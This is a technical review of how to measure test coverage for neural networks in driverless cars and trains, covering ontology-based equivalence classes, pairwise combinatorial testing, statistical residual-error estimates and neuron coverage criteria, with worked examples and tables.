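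A new test is consistent if its evaluation agrees with those of all earlier tests in its class. According to Cheng and Yan, developers respond to an inconsistent test by changing the network if it is at fault. If they judge that the network works as it should, the class was too coarse and they refine the categories. In Cheng and Yan's example, a detector misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow, and the developers would add an attribute for snow and divide the vehicles ahead into white ones and others.

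There are two ways to refine the classes. A *cut* replaces one value of an attribute with two. If a pedestrian detector finds people in carnival costumes but misses a person in a foil blanket, its developers could split the clothing value "unusual" into foil blankets and all other unusual clothing. A cut is effective if the new test no longer shares a class with any test that had a different result. An *expansion* adds an attribute with two values, and assigns one to all the earlier tests and the other to the new test.

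An expansion is always effective because the new test gets its own class, so a tester could explain away any failure by adding an attribute that applies only to the failed image. A refinement is informative only if further images with the new value also tend to fail. A refinement also does not fix the network. The car will still meet people in foil blankets, so the developers must either improve the network or exclude these cases from the ODD.

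Refinement also invalidates earlier claims of completeness. Suppose the tests covered all 396 classes before the developers split off foil blankets. The new clothing value can combine with the other attributes in 99 ways, so there are now 495 classes. If only the newly found image shows a foil blanket, 98 classes are empty and coverage drops from 100% to 80%.

Lost coverage is easier to restore under a criterion that requires only that every pair of attribute values occur together in some test. Three more images of people in foil blankets could then be enough, if the four images together include every kind of weather, time of day, road and degree of occlusion. Cheng and Yan show that for $m$ attributes with at most $S$ values each, $\binom{m}{k} S^k$ tests are always enough to cover all combinations of values of any $k$ attributes, and at most $\binom{m}{k-1} S^k$ more restore the coverage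 after one refinement. With 50 yes-or-no attributes and $k = 2$, these limits are 4,900 tests initially and 200 more after the developers add an attribute. Covering every class would take $2^{50}$ tests, about a million billion.

When the inputs are a few numbers, a program can choose where to cut their ranges into classes. Cheng and Yan's algorithm begins with one interval for each input, so all tests start in the same class, and then considers them one at a time. When a test's evaluation differs from that of an earlier test in its class, the algorithm finds the nearest earlier tests and moves the new test towards each of them in small steps until the evaluation changes. It uses the shortest of these distances to place the cut, which prevents the new class from consisting of a single point. If the resulting intervals would be too small, it tries another input, and it issues a warning if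 no input works.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a small lane-keeping network that computes a steering angle from six numbers. They counted two tests as agreeing if the angles fell in the same range, out of five running from strong left to strong right. The table shows how many intervals the algorithm produced for each input. For the last column, the algorithm tried the inputs in reverse order when looking for a place to cut.

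| Input | After 1,000 tests | After 80,000 tests | After 1,000 tests, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral velocity | 28 | 41 | 1 |
| Yaw angle rate | 14 | 22 | 3 |
| Lateral deviation | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| Relative yaw angle | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The number of intervals grew slowly after about 40,000 tests because, as Cheng and Yan explain, most new tests were consistent with the existing ones. But multiplying the interval counts after 80,000 tests gives about 11.7 million classes, so more than 99% of the classes contained no test, and a test that lands in an empty class is automatically consistent. Many tests probably did share a class, since real driving data cluster, but the slow growth alone is weak evidence that the classes had become uniform.

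The partition also depends on arbitrary choices. Lateral velocity has 28 intervals in one order and only one in the other, although the network and the tests are the same. The intervals are one way of separating the tests run so far, and they do not show where the network's behaviour changes.

A second experiment, with a network for adaptive cruise control, had a similar result. After 10,000 tests, the three inputs that varied had 307, 70 and 5 intervals, which combine into over 107,000 classes.

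Neither network processes images. An image has too many pixels to split on one at a time, and a split on one pixel's brightness would mean nothing to a tester. For a camera network, a person has to notice that the missed pedestrians are crouching and then add that attribute. Requiring exact agreement within a class is also too strict for such a network. If the network fails, with no pattern, on 1% of the images in a class, 100 tests will include at least one failure about 63% of the time, and repeated splitting will not produce uniform classes. It seems more sensible to split a class when the failure rates in its parts clearly differ, which would extend Cheng and Yan's procedure to the statistical form of the hypothesis.

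### Taking the classes from the trained network

Peleska and colleagues derive the classes from the network itself, which avoids the mismatch between description and behaviour. They apply this method to a driverless freight train whose cameras must detect obstacles on the track.

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The network assigns a result to every point, and all the points with the same result form a *classification cluster*, for example every image in which the network reports a vehicle. Peleska and colleagues consider these clusters too coarse and divide them into smaller classes. They treat two images in a cluster as equivalent if they can be connected by a *null curve*, a continuous path of images along which the network's result stays constant. A cluster can therefore contain several classes, separated by images for which the network gives a different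 result.

To follow a null curve, the method condenses the network's output into one number $f(x)$ that has the same value throughout the cluster. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which $f$ increases fastest, and $f$ stays constant if the path always runs at right angles to it:

$$\nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \dot\gamma(t) = 0$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the image at point $t$ on the path and $\dot\gamma(t)$ is the direction of travel. Where the gradient is zero, the path can go in any direction. A program can calculate the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of the network's layers. The idea comes from Benfenati and Marta, who used differential geometry and smooth approximations of each layer. Peleska and colleagues simplify it to ordinary calculus and show that it also works with the functions networks actually use, some of which have sharp corners.

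All members of such a class receive the same result by definition, so one test reveals the result for the whole class. That result can still be wrong. A picture of an empty track may lie in an obstacle class and cause a needless stop. A picture of a real obstacle may also lie outside all the obstacle classes, which is far more dangerous because the train then does not brake. The open question is how many real obstacles the classes leave out.

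Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose a statistical test for this. It uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy, each with one random picture card inside, to own every card in the series. In the test, the packets are images of obstacles from a large database and the cards are the network's $\ell$ obstacle classes. The tester draws images at random until every known class has come up at least once. If an image belongs to class $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is

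$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Bigl(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \bigl(1 - e^{-p_i x}\bigr)\Bigr)\,dx$$

For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives about 10.1 draws, nearly all of them spent waiting for the rarer class.

If many of the images fit none of the classes, the developers retrain the network with more data, determine the new classes and start again. Otherwise, the tester uses the observed frequencies of the classes to estimate the residual error, which is the probability that an obstacle belongs to a class missed during training. Peleska and colleagues add an upper confidence limit to this estimate.

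Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to counting the misses in a random sample, which takes very many images when errors are rare. Using classes may not reduce the number of images by much. If an overlooked class accounts for a share $q$ of all obstacles, $n$ random draws contain no example of it with probability $(1-q)^n$, whatever the tester knows about the other classes. Ruling out a share of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 draws. A smaller sample is enough only if the tester has further reason to think that an overlooked class cannot be that rare.

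The train's design reduces the accuracy each network needs. Each detection module has two channels, preferably one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules, and the system misses an obstacle only if all three miss it. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently of the others, a module misses $0.04^2 = 0.16\%$, and the system misses $0.0016^3$, about four in a billion. Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate of roughly $3.4 \cdot 10^{-10}$ per hour, well below the tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$.

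A hidden subgroup can invalidate this calculation. If 2% of obstacles are dark objects at dusk that every channel misses, the system will miss them too, no matter how many channels with the same weakness are added. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore include a separate statistical test of independence in their procedure.

It is unknown whether constructing the classes scales to real camera images. Peleska and colleagues tried it on a small network for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They left railway images for later because no public database of railway obstacles existed. Wiesbrock and Großmann doubt that there will be enough labelled data for more complex tasks, or that connected sets of complex images will form a manageable partition. In September 2026, Wiesbrock still considered the question open. He also objects that the method assumes the available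 data are complete and representative, so it cannot detect bias in them.

The geometry of image space is a reason to share these doubts. A null curve between two images proves that they belong to the same class, but if the program finds none, it may have missed one. An MNIST image has 784 values, whereas a 1920 × 1080 colour image has about 6.2 million, and in a space with that many dimensions the program could easily count one class as many. The method also assumes that each image has one result. An object detector returns a list of boxes, so someone would first have to define when two lists count as the same.

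Even if the method scaled, its classes would have no names, so a tester who learned that class 212 was empty would not know what to photograph. Retraining the network also replaces the classes, as it does for methods that define classes by which neurons an image activates. An ontology class such as "fog, day, rural, partial occlusion, light clothing" stays the same after retraining.

### How fine should the classes be?

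Wiesbrock and Großmann use body height to illustrate the problem of choosing classes. A tester could treat people from 1.65 to 1.80 m as one class or split them at 1.72 m, and nothing about height itself makes either choice better. They propose refining the partition until the tester expects the same failure probability for every member of a class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible, arguing that any approximation is better than none.

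That advice seems too strong when the number of test images is fixed. Suppose the tester has only 20 images for the class in which 5% of the people are crouching. If the tester splits the class by pose and takes ten images of each kind, the network fails on all ten crouching people, which exposes the problem. If the tester instead splits it by whether people carry a bag in the left or the right hand, each new class still has about 5% crouching people. The chance of seeing none of them in the 20 images is still 36%, and each class now has only ten images. If a class passes all 20 of its tests, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but with ten tests that limit rises to 26%. Precise claims about a single class need far more images. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% takes 9,326 tests.

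Splitting a class helps only if the network behaves differently on the two parts. Otherwise, it just spreads the tests more thinly. If every image were its own class, all classes would be perfectly uniform, but the tester would learn nothing about images they had not run.

A tester can use different levels of detail for different classes. Cheng and Yan suggest a hierarchy in which the coverage of "vehicle" combines the figures for cars, trucks and other vehicles. Similarly, the tester of the pedestrian detector could start with coarse classes and split only those in which the failures have something in common. The tester should confirm each split on new images, because at the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty irrelevant attributes will appear to separate the failures from the successes by chance.

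## Measuring coverage when combinations are too many

Every attribute that testers add to an ontology multiplies the number of classes by the number of values the attribute can take. The pedestrian detector has 432 classes before any exclusions. Adding a pose attribute with four values would raise this to 1,728, and also adding a lens attribute with three values (clean, wet, dirty) would raise it to 5,184. With enough attributes, the share of classes covered stops being a useful measure. A street scene described by 20 attributes with four values each has about 1.1 trillion classes, so a varied set of 5,000 images and a set of 50 both cover practically 0% of them.

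### Counting pairs of values

Testers of ordinary software avoid this problem by counting combinations of a few attributes at a time. A *k*-way combination is a choice of $k$ attributes with one value for each, so "fog, dark clothing" is a 2-way combination, or pair. The *k*-way coverage of a test set is the fraction of allowed *k*-way combinations that occur in at least one test. A test set with full *k*-way coverage is called a covering array of strength $k$.

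Each image of a pedestrian covers ten pairs at once, because there are ten ways to choose two of the five attributes. Adding an attribute also increases the number of pairs much more slowly than the number of classes, so the twenty-attribute street scene has only 3,040 pairs.

The table shows the counts for the pedestrian detector without its rule against fog at night. The last column follows from a lower limit for covering arrays given in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026). This limit is the product of the $k$ largest numbers of values.

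| $k$ | Combinations to cover | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 |
| 2 | 115 | 16 |
| 3 | 387 | 48 |
| 4 | 648 | 144 |
| 5 | 432 | 432 |

Covering every pair of values requires at least 16 images, because weather and clothing have four values each and an image can show only one of their 16 combinations. Covering every triple requires at least 48, because weather, clothing and any third attribute, with its three values, form 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations.

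Sixteen images are enough to cover all 115 pairs. A known orthogonal array has 16 rows and five columns. Each column has four values, and any two columns contain each of the 16 possible pairs exactly once. Time, road and occlusion have only three values each, so the tester adds a placeholder fourth value to each, then replaces every placeholder with any real value. This loses no real pair, because only pairs with a placeholder disappear. The next table shows one result. Each cell is one image and gives its time, road and occlusion.

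| | Light | Dark | Reflective | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | day, urban, none | dusk, motorway, partial | night, rural, partial | day, rural, heavy |
| **Rain** | dusk, rural, partial | day, urban, heavy | dusk, motorway, none | night, urban, none |
| **Snow** | night, motorway, heavy | night, urban, partial | day, rural, heavy | dusk, motorway, none |
| **Fog** | day, urban, partial | night, rural, none | dusk, urban, heavy | day, motorway, partial |

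These images cover 16 of the 432 classes, or 3.7%, and at most 160 of the 387 triples. A 64-row orthogonal array gives a covering array for triples in the same way, so the smallest such array has between 48 and 64 images.

The saving grows with the number of attributes. For yes-or-no attributes, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the known exact minimum number of tests that cover all pairs. It is the smallest $N$ for which the number of attributes is at most $\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$. Ten attributes have 1,024 full combinations, but six tests cover all their pairs. For 50 attributes, nine tests are enough, far below the upper bound of 4,900 from Cheng and Yan's general formula.

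### Asking for more than one image per combination

One image of a dark-clothed pedestrian in fog is little evidence about such pedestrians, and some combinations matter more than others. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) therefore lets experts set how many images each combination needs. Its measure is called quantitative *k*-projection coverage because looking at only $k$ of the attributes is like projecting points onto a lower-dimensional space.

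Let $\Delta$ be a choice of $k$ attributes and $c$ an allowed combination of their values. Let $n_\Delta(c)$ be the number of test images that contain $c$, and $w_\Delta(c)$ the number required. Written with these symbols, the coverage is

$$\text{cov}_k = \frac{\sum_{\Delta} \sum_{c} \min\bigl(n_\Delta(c),\, w_\Delta(c)\bigr)}{\sum_{\Delta} \sum_{c} w_\Delta(c)}$$

The minimum in the numerator prevents surplus images of one combination from making up for missing images of another. For example, three hundred images of light clothing on a clear day count only up to the required number.

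To avoid setting a number for every combination, experts give each attribute value a whole-number weight. The number of images required for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If fog has weight 3, dark clothing 2 and all other values 1, the test set needs six images of dark clothing in fog, three of fog with each other value, two of dark clothing with each other value, and one of every remaining pair. Cheng and colleagues also allow the sum or the maximum instead.

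Their example has three attributes with three values each and six data points. The points fall into three classes, with three, two and one points, and no two classes share a value. Every value has weight 2. Coverage is then 15/18, or 83%, for single values, 18/108, or 17%, for pairs, and 6/216, or 3%, for full classes. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without its $k$ and its weights.

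Suppose the tester of the pedestrian detector wants ten images for every pair. (Multiplying two equal whole-number weights can't give 10, since 10 is not a square, but taking their maximum can, with a weight of 10 for every value.) The requirements add up to 1,150, and the 16 images in the table contribute 160, so their coverage drops from 100% to 14%. The tester now needs at least 160 images, ten for each pair of weather and clothing.

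With 160 images, the tester could reach 100% pair coverage by photographing the same 16 classes ten times each, which would leave 416 classes empty. Combining two of the 64-row arrays with two of the 16-row ones also takes 160 images, but includes every triple at least twice. Pair coverage is 100% for both sets, so it doesn't show that the second is more varied. A tester who collects more images should check triple coverage too.

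### What an exclusion rule changes

Excluding fog at night removes 36 of the 432 classes but only one of the 115 pairs. It also removes ten triples, one for each value of road, occlusion and clothing. Excluding conditions therefore reduces the work much less under pair coverage than under full class coverage.

The rule does affect which images the tester can use. In the table, the pedestrian in dark clothing in fog stands on a rural road at night. Deleting that image also loses six allowed pairs, including "fog, dark" and "rural, none", which occur in no other image. If the tester instead changes its time from night to day, the 16 images cover all 114 remaining pairs. In a larger ontology with many rules, such changes may leave other pairs uncovered.

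Rules also make coverage harder to calculate, because together they can exclude combinations that no single rule excludes. If icy roads occur only in winter, and trees have no leaves in winter, then no image can show an icy road with trees in leaf. Unless the program derives this exclusion, it will count the combination as missing, and coverage will never reach 100%.

Cheng and colleagues prove that computing full class coverage is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method, because the program has to know how many classes the rules allow. For *k*-way coverage with a fixed $k$, the program only has to check, for each combination, whether at least one allowed class contains it. They show that this puts the calculation in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may take very long to find. Without rules,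 the time needed to calculate *k*-way coverage grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. For an ontology with a few hundred pairs, the checks for allowed classes should be feasible in practice.

Finding the smallest test set is a separate problem. For coverage of single values without rules, Cheng and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds it. The algorithm builds each new test by choosing, for every attribute, a value that still lacks images. For coverage of triples, they prove that deciding whether just one more test can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard, even without rules.

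The proof translates a logical puzzle into a test set. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each, such as "A or not B or C". For each clause, the proof adds to the existing tests one that contains exactly the three values that would make the clause false. A new test that adds a missing triple for every choice of three attributes then exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for selecting the best next test would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

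Serra and colleagues point out that, for yes-or-no attributes, the smallest test set that covers every allowed pair is easy to find when no pairs are forbidden, but NP-hard to find when some are. They offer an exact algorithm for the constrained problem and a faster one that often finds the minimum. A slightly larger set does little harm in a perception test, since most testers will want several images per pair anyway.

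### Choosing the next image

Cheng and colleagues select new tests one at a time with 0-1 integer programming, in which a solver looks for the best way to set a list of variables to 0 or 1 under given constraints. The variable $x_{i,j}$ is 1 if the new image has value $j$ on attribute $i$. An image has exactly one weather and exactly one time of day, so for every attribute

$$\sum_j x_{i,j} = 1$$

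For every combination $c$ that still needs images, a further variable $o_c$ is 1 if the new image contains it. The constraint that connects the two kinds of variable is

$$0 \;\le\; \sum_{(i,j) \in c} x_{i,j} - k\, o_c \;\le\; k-1$$

For the pair "fog, dark", $k$ is 2. If the image has both values, the sum is 2 and the right-hand limit forces $o_c$ to be 1. If it has only one, the sum is 1 and the left-hand limit forces $o_c$ to be 0. The solver maximises the total of the $o_c$, which is the number of needed combinations the image covers. To exclude fog at night, the tester adds the constraint $x_{\text{weather, fog}} + x_{\text{time, night}} \le 1$. After each new image, the program updates the counts and runs the solver again.

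Each step finds the best next image, but the resulting set may not be the smallest possible. The method's advantage is that it can start from images a company already has. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the method became part of the nn-dependability-kit software package.

Cheng and colleagues tried this method on a detector for the car in front. They described scenes by weather, the curve of the lane, the number of lanes, the lane the car is in, and whether there is a vehicle ahead or an oncoming one. One rule excludes a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72 classes and 69 pairs. They began with five images. Their program selected six more scenes, and a driving simulator produced the images. Together, the 11 images covered every pair. The trial showed that the process works from selecting a scene to producing its image,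 but they did not measure whether the added images expose more of the detector's errors.

### Gaps in existing image collections

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied pair coverage to larger collections at the engineering company Bosch. Their domain model for one scene, a child crossing in front of a car at a junction, has ten attributes. Seven describe the surroundings, such as the sky, the state of the road surface, and shadows on it. The other three are the type of road user (adult or child), the pose, and the contrast with the background.

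The model has 11,520 combinations. An illustrative rule that a wet or icy road always shows reflections removes 2,304 of them, leaving 9,216. The rule removes only two of the 323 pairs of attribute values. PICT, a free combinatorial testing tool, covered the remaining 321 pairs with 21 tests. It needed 73 tests for all triples, 210 for all combinations of four attributes, and 4,393 for all combinations of eight.

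Bosch's team already had eight scenarios for this scene, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or about 55%. PICT accepts existing tests as "seeds" and generates only what is missing, in this case 15 further tests. The total of 23 is only two more than the 21 needed when starting from scratch, so the team could keep its earlier work with little extra testing. The generated tests are descriptions such as "night, fog, wet road, jogger, low contrast", which the team can give to a simulator or to the people planning the next test drives.

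Gladisch and colleagues also examined random selection. Sets of 21 tests missed 28.5 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. Images collected from real driving would do much worse, because the study's random selection made rare and common values equally likely. If 1% of images show fog and 2% of pedestrians wear reflective clothing, and the two are independent, one image in 5,000 shows both. A tester would need about 15,000 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one example.

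The method also works when developers discover a new attribute. A larger Bosch model of roads and lanes has 15 attributes and 1.8 trillion combinations, for which PICT generated 420 tests. The team then added road friction with four levels. If all 420 existing tests had normal friction, 63 new tests restored full pair coverage. If friction had varied at random across the existing tests, no new tests were necessary in nine of ten trials. Unrecorded variation can therefore be useful later, if developers can still determine the values.

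Gladisch and colleagues had no detailed descriptions of weather or clothing for public datasets, so they used the datasets' labels for kinds of object instead. They gave each kind one yes-or-no attribute, which is "yes" if the image contains at least 50 pixels of it.

| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Combinations of two | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
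| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Thousands of street images did not fully cover a list that 13 well-chosen tests could cover. In Cityscapes, four more images would complete the training set's coverage, and five more would complete the validation set's. The validation set contained no tunnels, so it could not show how a network performs in one. In A2D2, a dataset from Audi, the least varied attributes included speed bumps and dirt from rain.

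Many of the missing combinations are not worth collecting. In the Cityscapes training set, three labels had the same value in every image: the car carrying the camera, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. A label that never varies misses at least two of the four possible combinations with each other label. These three labels account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing combinations, and without them coverage would be about 98%. Someone has to decide which gaps reflect a missing kind of scene and which result from how the camera was mounted or the labels were defined.

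Even a figure of 98% would measure only the coverage of objects that appear in the same image, not how many of those images show fog or what the pedestrians in them are wearing.

### From an ontology to a list of factors

Tools such as PICT take a flat list of factors and their values, so an ontology, with its hierarchies, parts and relations, has to be converted before they can use it. Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020) automate this step in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*. Their method converts an ontology of a vehicle's environment into an input model for combinatorial testing, generates a suite of abstract tests from the model, and maps these to concrete tests that a simulator can run. They present two conversion algorithms and compare how well each suits ontologies of different sizes. In a case study with an example from the car industry, they tested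 an automated driving function and concluded from these first results that the approach is usable in practice. The case study concerns driving behaviour, so it is not evidence about perception networks.

The way a converter handles an ontology's structure can change what coverage the resulting tests guarantee. If it puts the five attributes of the pedestrian example in one list, 16 tests cover all pairs. If it processes the ontology part by part, it handles the pedestrian and the surroundings separately. The pedestrian has two attributes (occlusion and clothing) with 12 combinations. The surroundings have three (weather, time and road), and 12 tests cover all of their pairs. The converter then has to join the 12 pedestrians to the 12 surroundings. Using each once gives 12 tests, which can't contain all 16 pairs of weather and clothing. Joining every pedestrian to every surrounding gives 144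 tests, nine times as many as with the single list.

The values in an input model matter as much as its structure. Baumann, Koroglu and Wotawa argue in *On the Impact of Input Models on the Fault Detection Capabilities*, based on experiments with ordinary programs, that how testers abstract inputs notably affects how many faults the tests can find. The catch-all clothing value "unusual" is one such abstraction.

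### Do a few factors explain a network's failures?

Pair coverage is a sensible target only if pairs of values trigger most failures, which is the third premise of the coverage argument. This premise has good support for ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports from several projects, which found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that testing combinations of six values was enough to detect nearly all faults.

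These figures make sense for programs, where a fault is often in a branch that runs only under one or two conditions. If the code for "rain and night" is wrong, any test with rain at night will run it. A network has no such branches, and its failures may depend on more conditions at once. Darkness, snow, dark clothing and occlusion may each make a pedestrian slightly harder to detect, and the network may fail only when all four occur together. Such a network would pass all 16 images in the table, because the pedestrian in dark clothing in snow at night is only partly hidden.

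Even when only two factors matter, one image per pair may not be enough. If the network misses 20% of pedestrians in dark clothing in fog, whatever the other attributes are, it will usually pass a test with a single image of this pair, while ten independent images would reveal at least one failure with a probability of 89%. For a perception network, the third premise therefore requires Cheng and colleagues' weights as well as the right $k$.

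In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) provide the most direct support for networks. They tested whether results for one or two alterations predict the results for three or four. They blurred, brightened, zoomed or otherwise altered images, applying each alteration at one of five strengths or not at all. With three kinds of alteration, there are 216 settings: one with no alteration, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. For each setting, they measured robustness, the share of test inputs on which the network is still correct.

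If alterations acted independently, their effects would multiply. A network that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate alterations would keep 50.4% under all three. Alterations often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a small statistical model on the settings with one or two alterations and used it to predict the rest. Across four image tasks and one language task, its predictions of average robustness were off by less than 7%. The method avoided 60–80% of the runs.

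This supports a weaker version of the premise, that results for pairs can predict *average* performance under larger combinations. It doesn't show that a network that does well on pairs also does well on triples, and in the experiments accuracy fell further as more alterations were combined. The predictions also relied on many images per setting, whereas a minimal covering array may have only one image per pair. Blur can be added to any photograph at a chosen strength, but controlling clothing or occlusion in the same way requires a simulator or an image generator.

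Wan and Wang (2026) found in *M3-Test* that averages can hide a great deal in visual question answering. The systems they tested answer written questions about images, unlike the perception networks in a car, but the experiment tests combinations unusually thoroughly. They took 1,500 questions and altered the images in five ways (such as blur and noise) and the text in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gave every question 20 versions with only the image altered, 20 with only the text altered, and 400 with both altered. They ran all of them on four models.

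For each of two Qwen models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that the model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single alteration. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the versions that combined alterations, but 26–29% of the questions had at least one such failure. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, so chance variation explains little of this result.

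They then measured how many of these vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 of the 400 combined versions. One method was a covering array whose four factors were the kind and strength of the image alteration and the kind and strength of the text alteration. It needs at least 25 tests because images and text each have five kinds of alteration. Wan and Wang built theirs by merging values in an orthogonal array, as in the pedestrian example.

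| How the tester chooses 25 versions | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance but missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions, although they contained every pair of values from any two of the four factors. Failures on the missed questions depended on more specific combinations. Testing the strongest alterations first found more vulnerable questions than any of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried. But of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations, 11–14% still failed on another.

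The study also shows that what "all pairs" means depends on the choice of factors. If the altered image is one factor with 20 values and the altered text is another, covering all pairs takes all 400 combined versions. With four factors, it takes only 25. Both test sets have 100% pair coverage, but only the larger one finds every failure among the 400. Testers should therefore list the factors alongside any pair coverage figure they report.

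One response is to require larger combinations where there is reason to think they matter. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving, moves in this direction by measuring coverage of selected pairs as well as single categories, because driving failures often arise when a context and a behaviour occur together. It merges the two measures into one weighted score, which can hide low coverage in one of them. With equal weights, 100% for single categories and 60% for pairs give a score of 80%. Reporting the two separately seems better.

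For the pedestrian detector, weather, time of day and clothing together largely determine the contrast between a person and the background. The tester could require all 48 combinations of these three factors, and only pairs of values for everything else. 48 images are enough to meet both requirements if road and occlusion are chosen suitably. The rule against fog at night removes four of the 48 combinations.

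Past failures can guide the choice further, as they did in Wan and Wang's experiment, but collecting them takes many runs. Learning the order from three other models took between about 327,000 and 420,000 runs. That many runs are easier to justify for a company that tests every new version of its network, because it can reuse the results of the earlier versions.

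## Coverage measured inside the network

A tester can also measure how much of the network a test set activates. This requires access to the network's internal values, but no ontology or tags. Most such measures imitate code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that its tests run. Code coverage itself is of little use for testing a neural network. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, point out that a network's logic lies in its weights rather than in branches of code, so one image may run nearly every line.

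### Neuron coverage and its refinements

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by trained weights and adds them up. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron $n$ is active on input $x$ if its output $v_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. For a test set $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

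$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : v_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the weights of a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Writing $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ for "replace a negative number with zero", the neurons are

$$a_1 = [4x + y]_+,\quad a_2 = [-2y]_+,\quad a_3 = [-x + y]_+$$
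$$b_1 = [2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3]_+,\quad b_2 = [3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3]_+,\quad b_3 = [-a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3]_+$$

| Input $(x, y)$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| B: (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| C: (1, −0.1) | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, input A activates four of the six neurons, or 67%. A and B together activate all six, so two inputs are enough for full neuron coverage.

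Later criteria are harder to satisfy. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes several that use the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data. Suppose this range was 0 to 10 for every neuron in the example. *k*-multisection neuron coverage divides each range into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With five sections, the three inputs reach three of the five for $b_1$, or 60%. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions that the tests reach outside the range, one below and one above for each neuron. Only $b_2$ leaves its range, so the tests cover one of the twelve regions, or 8%. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, and the tests cover one of those six, or 17%.

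Sun and colleagues instead adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion for the most critical aircraft software. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. They treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Under their sign-sign criterion, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if the condition neuron is the only one in its layer that switches between active and inactive, and the decision neuron also switches. Between B and C, only $a_1$ switches in the first layer, while $b_1$ and $b_3$ switch in the second, which covers two of the nine pairs between the hidden layers. Input A covers no further pairs, because at least two first-layer neurons switch between A and either of the other inputs. The same three inputs that give 100% neuron coverage therefore give 22% sign-sign coverage.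 Sun and colleagues' three other criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value.

### Are images equivalent if they activate similar neurons?

DeepTest explicitly assumes that "all inputs that have similar neuron coverage are part of the same equivalence class". Tian and colleagues take this to mean that the network behaves similarly on inputs in the same class, so testing one sample from each class is enough.

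Taken literally, the assumption is doubtful even in the small network, where inputs A and C both have a coverage of 67% but share only two active neurons. A stricter version would put two inputs in one class only if they activate exactly the same neurons. One of the networks that Tian and colleagues tested has a part with 1,427 neurons, which allows $2^{1427}$ patterns. Many of these can't occur, but most images would probably still be the only member of their class. Sun and colleagues discuss a criterion based on such patterns and consider it computationally intractable.

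Tian and colleagues support their assumption with experiments on three networks that steer a car from camera images. The rank correlation between an image's neuron coverage and the steering angle was 0.78 for one network, but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. All three correlations were statistically significant, and Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage is a good approximation of the diversity of inputs and outputs. This seems too generous for the two networks with weak correlations. A correlation with the steering angle also doesn't show that errors fall into the same classes, since the same angle can be right on one road and wrong on another.

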